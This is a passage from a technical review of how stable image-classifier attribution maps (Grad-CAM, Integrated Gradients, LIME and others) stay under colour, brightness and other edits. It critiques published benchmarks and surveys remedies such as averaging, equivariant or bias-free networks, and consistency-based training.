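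Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, instead multiply consistency by "responsiveness", which is how well the similarity of two maps predicts whether the class changed, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This is less effective against the disc, which would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5. Its product of 0.5 would be higher than the 0.48 of a real method with 0.6 and 0.8. The harmonic mean avoids this because the disc's sensitivity is zero. Their experiments cover noise, blur, compression and deliberate attacks, but no colour changes.

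### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar apply the filter more strictly, discarding every pair whose top class changes. Their benchmark, published in April 2026, covers Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME on the networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16. The images come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. It applies five edits, each at one strength: rotation by 15 degrees, a shift by 20 pixels, brightness multiplied by 1.5, random noise and strong JPEG compression.

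For each surviving pair, they calculate three measures and average them to get a composite score. The measures are SSIM; Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size; and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map, as a share of all the values in either top 100. The table gives the main ImageNet results.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
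|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM also has the highest composite score on the other two datasets. The gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is about twice the largest difference between networks for any one method, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of network.

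The benchmark's formula converts rank correlations from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.5 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The published correlations seem to be already converted, since the composite scores match the formula only if they are. On the usual scale, the correlation would then be 0.93 for Grad-CAM, but only 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for LIME. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation so close to zero.

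### The brightened photographs that went missing

The benchmark includes changes in brightness, but not in hue or saturation. The supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gives the share of ImageNet photographs that kept their top class after each edit.

| Network | Rotation | Noise | Brightness × 1.5 | Shift | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 70.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
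| DenseNet-121 | 58.4% | 70.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 68.3% | 71.3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.7% | 73.0% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With 40,000 photographs, under 0.1% means fewer than 40 pairs. This contradicts the main paper, which reports that the smallest number of surviving pairs in any of its 240 conditions was 553, or 1.4% of the ImageNet photographs.

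The brightness figure also conflicts with what is known about such networks. Tětková and Hansen chose a brightness range that went up to 95, so that the correct class's average probability would fall by at least 10%. Multiplying by 1.5 raises an 8-bit channel value by at most 85, because anything above 170 clips. If that changed the class of 999 photographs in 1,000, a ResNet50 would have lost nearly all its average probability for the correct class well within their range. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 kept 84.5% of its accuracy even without colour.

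Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that brightening saturates the pixels and that a shift leaves an unfamiliar black border. But shifting a 224-pixel-wide photograph by 20 pixels blacks out about 9% of it, and rotating it by 15 degrees blacks out about 10%, so it is hard to see why the ResNet-50 would still predict the same class for 58.8% of the rotated photographs but almost none of the shifted ones.

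On COCO, retention after brightening is also under 0.1% for all four networks. With only 80 classes, even two unrelated sets of predictions would usually agree at least 1.25% of the time.

The averages in the main paper point to a possible cause. Its average retention after rotation is 30.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. Entering zero for all four networks on ImageNet produces exactly these values, but the supplement gives 35.7% to 68.3% for those networks. By contrast, the main paper's average retention for ImageNet, 63.3%, counts only rotation and noise, and would be about 25% with the other three edits included. A zero therefore seems to stand for a missing result in at least one place. The same may have happened with brightness, in which case the tiny retention rates do not measure how the networks behave.

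The brightness scores look unremarkable. Across the four networks on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scores 0.82 to 0.87, Integrated Gradients 0.50 to 0.55, GradientSHAP 0.47 to 0.51 and LIME 0.39 to 0.44. These scores are based on either fewer than 40 highly unusual photographs per network or an unknown number of ordinary ones. The supplement includes a warning to interpret the scores with caution.

Only one brightness condition has a usable number of pairs. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 predicted the same class for 9.0% of the 10,000 images, or about 900. The methods rank in the same order there, with 0.643 for Grad-CAM, 0.470 for Integrated Gradients, 0.425 for GradientSHAP and 0.346 for LIME. But these images were enlarged sevenfold from 32 by 32 pixels, and the network assigned them ImageNet labels instead of the dataset's own.

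The brightness results therefore give weak support to the ranking of the methods and almost none to any particular level of stability. The ranking is better supported for ImageNet photographs under rotation and noise, where every network kept more than 14,000 pairs. The exact scores are less certain, because Grad-CAM's ImageNet results average 0.81 in the supplement but 0.722 in the main paper. The benchmark's finding that photometric edits disturb maps less than geometric ones is not evidence about colour either, because it mainly compares noise with rotation, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge.

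### What Grad-CAM's coarse grid absorbs

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute Grad-CAM's stability to its 7 by 7 grid. They compare the grid to a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad patterns. Two steps in the method have this effect. First, Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradient over the 49 cells. If a colour change alters the gradient in every cell by a random amount of about 1, the average changes by only about 1/7. The software then enlarges the 49 results to the size of the photograph, so neighbouring pixels rise and fall together.

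As a result, comparing the 150,528 values is effectively comparing 49. If one cell has a value of 0.9 and another 0.6, a disturbance of 0.1 does not reverse their order or the order of the thousands of pixels they cover, which explains the high rank correlation. The 100 highest values are much less stable. Grad-CAM has one value per pixel, repeated across the three channels, so the top 100 values cover only about 33 pixels at the peak of the map. If two neighbouring cells have values of 0.90 and 0.88, a slight disturbance can move the peak from one to the other, and the overlap may drop to zero.

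The grid also hides changes that matter, such as when the highlighted area moves from a bird's eye to its beak within one cell. Daroya and colleagues think this is why Grad-CAM did poorly on the bird photographs, where species can differ in small details. With the ResNet50, Grad-CAM's COSE on birds was 44.01%, compared with 60.05% for Integrated Gradients. With the ViT-B/16, however, Grad-CAM scored 64.80% and Integrated Gradients 60.42%, so coarseness can't be the only reason.

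Averaging the Integrated Gradients maps over the same 49 squares and comparing them again could separate the effect of Grad-CAM's grid from that of the rest of the method. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison. Without it, Grad-CAM's lead shows that coarse maps are steadier under these edits, but not that Grad-CAM identifies the evidence more reliably.

### How similarity measures disagree

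The three measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of maps. In the first example, a map has eight pixels with values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. After the edit, the first two pixels swap values with the next two, so the map begins 0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8. In the second example, two bright pixels keep their values of 1.0 and 0.9, while the six faint ones reverse their order, running from 0.06 down to 0.01 before the edit and from 0.01 up to 0.06 after it. The table treats each map as a single SSIM patch and omits SSIM's small constants.

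| What changes | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brightest pixels trade places | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| The faint pixels reverse their order | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1 |

A user looking at the heatmaps would notice the first change and miss the second. Rank correlation gives every pixel the same weight, including thousands of background pixels whose order hardly matters. Top-pixel overlap ignores the background but penalizes a shift to the next pixel as much as a shift to the other side of the photograph.

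SSIM has a different weakness. For two unrelated patches with the same average value, the covariance is zero and the index reduces to

$$\frac{C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Maps of pure noise score close to zero, as Binder and colleagues pointed out, but only if the variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are large compared with the constant $C$.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. If a few extreme pixels set the ends of that range, nearly all the others end up close together, and SSIM can then rate unrelated patches as very similar. For example, if two unrelated patches each have a standard deviation of 0.01, each variance is 0.0001. The benchmark's constant is 0.0009, so the SSIM is 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82. This effect could explain how Integrated Gradients gets an SSIM of 0.706 with a rank correlation not far above chance.

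Daroya and colleagues give a constant of 0.03, which would raise the result for the same two patches to 0.99. If their code uses that value, COSE overstates consistency and understates sensitivity for maps with a few strong peaks. But they report similar results with correlation instead of SSIM, which suggests that their main conclusions don't depend on the constant.

### Skin, tissue and contrast

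In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the contrast of about 2,000 photographs of skin lesions, an edit close to brightness and saturation changes. Accuracy went from 0.91 to 0.90 for a ResNet-50 and stayed at 0.93 for a ConvNeXt. They did not exclude individual image pairs whose prediction changed, but because accuracy fell so little, these pairs probably had little influence on the comparison of maps.

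They compared the maps using SSIM, the distance between the maps (lower is better), and a new measure called agreement. To calculate agreement, they blur both maps slightly, turn them into distributions that add up to one, and subtract the divergence between the two from 1, so a shift to a neighbouring pixel lowers agreement only a little. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and LibraGrad is a gradient-based method for transformers.

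| Network | Method | Agreement | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.28 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 11.86 |
| DenseNet-121 | SmoothGrad | 0.71 | 0.60 | 8.64 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM++ | 0.74 | 0.58 | 51.39 |
| ConvNeXt | SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.82 | 5.35 |
| Vision transformer | AttnLRP | 0.80 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
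| Vision transformer | LibraGrad | 0.88 | 0.76 | 36.60 |

On the DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM++ is steadier than SmoothGrad by agreement and SSIM, but less steady by distance. On the vision transformer, the steadier method also depends on the measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM++ is much steadier than SmoothGrad on the ResNet-50 but much less steady on the ConvNeXt. The distances partly reflect how much of the picture a method marks, since maps with large bright areas can change more than maps with a few bright specks. Repetto and colleagues conclude that no method is best by every criterion under this kind of everyday damage.

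Coarse maps can be less stable than finer ones. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, changed brightness, contrast and gamma slightly, by a factor of 1.15, and pooled the results with those for blur, compression and reduced resolution. On images like those in the training data, average stability was 0.891 for the finer Integrated Gradients maps and 0.611 for the coarse Grad-CAM++ maps. Integrated Gradients was also more stable on two other collections. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 16 images and the standard deviation for Grad-CAM++ was 0.380.

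Shakir and colleagues also show that a map can be stable when the diagnosis is wrong. Their network classified a melanoma as a harmless mole with 0.906 confidence, and the stability score for that image was 0.899. For a basal cell carcinoma that it classified correctly, the score was 0.677. Doctors therefore can't use stability to spot errors. This isn't a fault in the attribution methods, which may have described the mistaken decision accurately.

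The closest medical counterpart to a hue or saturation change is a change in the dyes that pathologists use to stain tissue. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* reports an experiment that varied the strength of two dyes, haematoxylin by 10% in either direction and eosin by 15%. The Grad-CAM maps from before and after the change had an average correlation of 0.86 for a Swin-T transformer and 0.71 for a ResNet-50. Both correlations are fairly high, but the images were selected as typical cases and Grad-CAM was the only explanation method tested.

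### Stability belongs to a model and a method together

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that no result from a single attribution method can show that transformers have steadier explanations, as the stained-tissue results might seem to suggest. They trained three networks in two phases to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays, then compared the maps from the two phases. All three networks performed almost equally well. The researchers kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that every network classified correctly in both phases, so changed predictions can't explain the differences between maps.

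Their main measure is the overlap between the areas where each map exceeds a fixed threshold. LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM that weights each grid position separately.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
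| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

By overlap, InceptionV3 has the steadiest maps with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the steadiest with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is an exaggeration, because ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both methods. By correlation, however, ResNet50V2 is the steadiest network with both methods, so the choice of measure matters at least as much here as the choice of method.

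The argument also applies to further training, although that is a different kind of change from brightening a photograph. In the contrast results for skin images, the better method by SSIM also differed between the ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked 11 methods by their average place on six measures, only one of which tests stability, and again the order depended on the network. SmoothGrad came first on eye images for a ResNet-50 but last overall for a vision transformer. CLIP's image network, which has the same design as that transformer but different training, produced a different order. Tětková and Hansen's three convolutional networks showed similar tendencies, so the order of the methods can persist across related designs, but it can't be assumed to hold for a new one.

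### Hue and saturation remain almost untested

Recent studies that change hue and saturation mostly measure predictions. *ColorBench* (2025) contains 493 images in which the researchers shifted the hue of the whole picture or parts of it by 90°, 180° and 270°. It tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, give the same answers after the shift. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes random hue shifts around the whole colour circle and saturation factors from 0.1 to 1.9 as tests for classifiers. Kihara and colleagues rotated the hue of ImageNet photographs and measured how much accuracy nine models lost.

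*MAGE* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It presents a network that detects tumours in stomach images, and separately tests the network's accuracy under hue shifts and how well its Grad-CAM maps match the tumour outlines. Combining the two tests would show whether the maps stay on a tumour when the hue changes.

None of these studies changes only the hue or only the saturation and then compares the maps for images whose prediction stays the same. For tissue images, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* calls the influence of staining on attribution maps an open question. It warns that differences between laboratories could change the maps even when the tissue has the same structure.

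## Ways to make maps steadier under colour changes

If saliency maps shift with the lighting, a user can average the maps from many recoloured copies of the image, choose a network that responds the same way to those copies, or train a network until its maps for them agree. Only averaging leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Averaging over recoloured copies

To average, the user recolours the photograph in several ways, computes a map for each copy and takes the mean. For a finite group $G$ of edits $t$, Crabbé and van der Schaar define the averaged map as

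$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G} e(t(x))$$

The hue shifts of 0°, 120° and 240° form such a group and never clip. Suppose a pixel has an importance of 0.9 in the original photograph, 0.3 after a 120° shift and 0.6 after a 240° shift, so its average is 0.6. If the user starts from the 120° copy instead, the three shifts produce the 120°, 240° and 360° versions of the original. A 360° shift changes nothing, so the mean uses the same three maps in a different order, and the pixel gets 0.6 again.

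The general proof follows the same steps. For any edit $h$ in the group,

$$e_{\text{inv}}(h(x)) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G} e(t(h(x))) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t'\in G} e(t'(x)) = e_{\text{inv}}(x)$$

where $t'$ stands for $h$ followed by $t$. As $t$ runs through the group, $t'$ also runs through every member exactly once, so both sums contain the same maps.

For hue, it is better to merge the channels before averaging. In a hue-invariant model, a gradient of (2, 1, −1) for red, green and blue becomes (−1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 2) in the other two copies. Averaging these channel by channel gives 0.67 for all three colours, which hides that blue counted against the class. Reversing each map's hue shift before averaging would also avoid this.

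The proof doesn't require the model to be invariant, so averaging produces an invariant map for any model, including the one that recognises apples from two cues. Suppose turning the red apple blue lowers the colour cue to 0.1, as turning it green does.

| Copy of the apple | Colour's share of the score | Shape's share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Blue | 0.05 | 0.75 |
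| Average, shown for all three | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The averaged map is the same for every colour-changed copy of the image, but it is wrong for all of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore advise enforcing invariance on an explanation only if the model itself is invariant.

The proof also doesn't cover most colour changes. Shifting the photograph's hue by 60°, for example, gives the three copies shifts of 60°, 180° and 300°, none of which was in the original set. Six shifts would cover that case but not a shift of 30°. For brightness, the only finite set of factors that works is 1 alone, because repeated brightening never leads back to the original. A copy that has lost detail to clipping also can't reproduce the maps of the original. Averaging over randomly chosen settings therefore gives only approximate invariance.

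Crabbé and van der Schaar tested averaging on concept-based explanations of heart traces shifted in time and pictures of clothes shifted in position. The invariance score rose steadily as they averaged over more shifts and became perfect once they used all of them. They did not test averaging on saliency maps or with colour changes.

### How many copies an average needs

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* studies averages over randomly recoloured copies. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values is likely to be from its expected value. With $m$ copies and probability $1-\delta$, the error at one position in the map is at most

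$$(z_u - z_l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $z_l$ and $z_u$ are the smallest and largest values the map can take there. Halving this limit takes four times as many copies, whatever the attribution method.

The methods differ in the range $z_u - z_l$. For gradients, the paper's bound on this range multiplies together the sizes of the weights in all the layers. For LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately, the bound doesn't depend on the weights.

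These limits are too loose to tell a user how many copies to make. The rule that follows only positive contributions has a range of 1, so 100 copies give a limit of 0.14 with 95% probability. But the map adds up to 1, and a photograph has 150,528 channel values, so the average value is below 0.00001. For the rule that doubles the positive share and subtracts the negative share, the range is $3\cdot 4^{n-1}$ in a network of $n$ layers, or about $10^{30}$ for 50 layers.

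In the experiments, the researchers made two separate batches of copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The hue shifts went up to 36° in either direction. They then averaged the maps in each batch and measured the distance between the two averages. Before rescaling, the distances for gradients were hundreds or thousands of times larger than those for LRP, partly because the maps had different scales. The table shows the gradient distance divided by the LRP distance after the researchers rescaled each average to the same length, with 100 copies per batch. A ratio above 1 means that the LRP averages agreed better than the averages of squared gradients.

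| Network | LRP, positive contributions only | LRP, positive share doubled, negative subtracted | LRP, positive contributions weighted 101 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (transformer) | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The positive-only rule needs fewer copies on all three networks, but on the transformer the third rule does much worse than gradients. The comparison also uses two batches made from the same photograph, so it doesn't test whether the average stays the same when the hue of the original photograph changes.

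Fast convergence may also make the maps less faithful, since the paper uses the same weight-free bound to explain why LRP maps change so little when researchers randomise a network's weights.

### Networks that share filters across hues

A network can also process the recoloured versions internally, as the hue-equivariant network of Lengyel and colleagues does by applying each filter at three hues. Shifting the image's hue by 120° makes the next version of a filter respond instead. The later layers keep the three sets of responses in order, which preserves the information about colour. The final step keeps only the largest response, which discards that information and makes the output invariant to these shifts.

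Two experiments with coloured handwritten digits show when each design helps. In the first, the networks had to name both the digit and its colour, and some combinations were rare among the 1,514 training images. The equivariant network classified 91.4% correctly, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary one, because it could apply what it had learned about a red 7 to a blue 7. The invariant network scored only 29.4%. It cannot tell the three colours apart, so even if it recognised every digit, it would score 33% by guessing the colour.

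In the second experiment, the networks only had to name the digit, and each digit had a typical hue with some random variation. The equivariant network did better than the invariant one while hue helped identify the digit. Once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48°, the invariant network was more accurate, since colour had become mostly noise.

The same team also tested a colour-invariant input layer on photographs, which removes the effects of lighting before the first ordinary layer. Lengyel reports that such a layer evens out activations throughout the network and reduces the difference between day and night images. Each table cell gives the accuracy on the original photographs, followed by the average accuracy over hue shifts around the whole colour circle. "Partly equivariant" means only the first two of four stages share filters across hues.

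| Network | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8%, 13.4% | 69.7%, 54.7% |
| Colour-invariant input layer | 68.7%, 59.0% | 65.8%, 64.6% |
| Fully equivariant | 68.2%, 33.3% | 66.9%, 56.9% |
| Partly equivariant | 68.4%, 33.3% | 70.0%, 62.3% |
| Ordinary, trained with colour changes | 68.8%, 68.4% | 69.4%, 67.1% |
| Fully equivariant, trained with colour changes | 74.2%, 73.9% | 65.6%, 64.5% |

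The fully equivariant network loses accuracy on ImageNet partly because it has fewer channels. Its filters need more parameters, so the researchers used fewer channels to keep the total about the same for all designs. The input layer also lowered accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, from 93.7% to 75.3%.

On the flower images, the equivariant network's accuracy peaked at hue shifts of −120°, 0° and 120° and fell between them. A network with the final pooling step has exactly the same output at those three angles, so the chain rule guarantees that its gradient maps match once the channels are merged with a signed sum. The same holds for Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline. Between those angles, the maps are not guaranteed to match. Training with colour changes makes accuracy more even across shifts, but a network whose output is nearly invariant can still have fragile gradients.

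*A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to saturation and luminance. Hue returns to its starting point after a full turn, but saturation has a minimum and a maximum. The earlier design by Yang and colleagues clipped saturation at the maximum, which lost information. The 2026 network instead places saturation values on a circle, where they rise to the maximum and then come back down. This reduced the average equivariance error for saturation from 0.445 to about 0.000005, where 0 is perfect.

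That near-perfect result applies to steps around the circle, whereas an ordinary saturation control stops at the end of its range. In a more typical test, the team reduced the saturation of Caltech-101 photographs by 0.5. An ordinary network then misclassified 56.3% of them, and the best of the new networks misclassified 40.0%. An ordinary network trained with AugMix, which combines several edits of each image, had an error of only 35.5% in the same test, although the paper describes its networks as consistently better than data augmentation.

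The results on stained tissue are stronger. On images from five hospitals, the error fell from 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 12.1% for a network equivariant to saturation alone. Adding hue and luminance raised it to 20.0%, probably because the researchers reduced the number of filters to keep the network the same size. Saturation was the most useful colour change to build in because it varied unevenly across the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that equivariance can reduce accuracy when colours hardly vary, so a laboratory would need to know how its own images vary before choosing a design.

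These experiments measured accuracy and internal responses, not saliency maps. It remains untested whether the more accurate networks also have steadier maps at intermediate hues or when saturation clips.

### Networks without bias terms

A simpler change for brightness is to remove the network's bias terms. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) proves that the outputs of a ReLU network without bias terms scale with the brightness of the input.

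Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and receives inputs of 0.8 and 0.5. Without a bias, it computes 1.1, and halving the inputs gives 0.55, so the unit stays active. With a bias of −0.8, it computes 0.3 for the original inputs but −0.25 for the halved ones, so the ReLU switches it off. Dimming the photograph can therefore change which units are active. If the network has no biases, the same units stay active and the gradient doesn't change.

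This is also why Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same map as Input×Gradient in such networks. The line from black to the image passes only through dimmer copies of the image, which all have the same gradient as the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) point out in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that one backward pass is therefore enough, instead of the usual 20 to 300.

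*Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on accuracy. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Factor applied to the input | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 21.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 73.8% |

Accuracy falls by about 1.6 percentage points at normal brightness, a loss that Hesse and colleagues call minor. At the darkest settings the benefit is largely theoretical, because multiplying an 8-bit image by 0.01 would leave only four possible values per channel. Training the ordinary networks on dimmed copies of images made them roughly comparable to the others for factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but not for smaller ones.

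Dimming still lowers the network's confidence. If it halves scores of 5, 3 and 1 for dog, wolf and cat, the dog's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The pattern of a map that explains the probability instead of the score can therefore change, because the probability's gradient combines the gradients of all three scores in proportions that depend on the probabilities.

Other common components can also add constants. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside many networks, subtracts a stored average, so Geng and colleagues replaced it in their ResNets. The usual normalisation of pixel values adds a constant too. The guarantee doesn't cover added brightness, hue shifts, saturation changes or clipped highlights.

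### Training networks to give matching maps

Ordinary data augmentation rewards a network for giving an altered photograph the right label, and in Tětková and Hansen's experiment it did not make the maps steadier relative to the predictions. A more direct approach adds a penalty for differences between the maps:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}\big(e(t(x)),\, t(e(x))\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises maps that don't match the target $t(e(x))$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a colour change, with the channels merged, the target is the original map.

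Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train with flipped photographs and find evidence by testing the network's output directly. They divide the image into 16 regions and add one at a time, always choosing the region that best supports the prediction, until the chosen regions alone give the class a score of 0.7. Training penalises the network if the corresponding region in the flipped photograph doesn't rank first at each step, or if those regions together don't reach the threshold. The method skips photographs that the network gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and those whose evidence covers too much of the image.

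For a ViT-B/16 transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, the new method raised stability under flipping from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.3%. The stability score measures how much the marked areas overlap and penalises large areas. Two earlier losses that compare gradient-based maps left stability at 0.14 and 0.13 and lowered accuracy to 91.9% and 92.6%. Training with the new method takes about twice as long per epoch as ordinary fine-tuning.

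Jiao and colleagues also report better faithfulness. In a test that reveals the most important regions first, their training raised the network's average class score from 0.450 to 0.684. This may exaggerate the improvement in the maps, because their loss explicitly trains the network to recognise objects from a few visible regions. That training would raise the score even if the maps were no more accurate.

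They also tested accuracy under cropping, rotation, warping and scaling, and on standard sets of corrupted images, but measured map stability only under flipping. The method could also be used with hue shifts, where the regions wouldn't have to move. For a task such as judging whether tomatoes are ripe, however, the penalty would make the network rely less on colour evidence it needs.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, come closer to colour changes. They use class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and keep a frozen copy of the original network as a reference. For each relevant class $c$, the loss is

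$$\big\|M_c(x)-M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|M_c(x')-M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

averaged over the map, where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ its corrupted copy, and $M_c^{\text{ref}}$ the map from the frozen network. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the corrupted copy's map has to match. Training alternates between this loss and ordinary classification of clean and corrupted images.

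The 15 corruptions include brightness, contrast, noise, blur, weather and compression, but not hue or saturation alone. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark's error score fell from 32.5 to 22.8 for brightness and from 51.1 to 18.6 for contrast. Ordinary fine-tuning gave scores of 29.7 and 32.5. These scores measure classification errors, not how much steadier the maps became. The method trains a separate network for each corruption, so a user whose photographs vary in both brightness and contrast would need a different version of the method.

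### Steadier maps and unchanged evidence

Penalising differences between maps may train the network to produce matching maps without making it rely on the same evidence. Jiao and colleagues raise this objection to losses based on gradient maps, because such maps don't reliably show what drives the prediction. The concern is serious because gradients can change a great deal while the scores barely move, so training could reshape the maps and leave the network's decisions almost unchanged.

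Training can change what the network relies on, whereas averaging changes only the map. Jiao and colleagues likewise distinguish updating a model from adjusting the explanation procedure for a fixed one. Covering parts of the image can show whether the update worked. In the two-cue model before the update, hiding the outline and stalk leaves the red apple's score at 0.8 but lowers the green apple's to 0.1. If training has taught the model to rely on shape for both apples, both scores should now fall sharply. If only the maps have changed, the scores will still be 0.8 and 0.1.

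A bias-free network passes the corresponding test for dimming by design. Halving the brightness of a photograph halves its score, whether or not a region is covered with black, so the region's share of the score stays the same.

Changing the model does not help an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use, because a map of the retrained network describes a different classifier. The auditor can still average the maps, but should report the result as each region's importance across a range of colours and show how much the individual maps differ. For the apple, colour's share averages 0.17 but ranges from 0.05 to 0.40, so reporting only the average would hide this variation.
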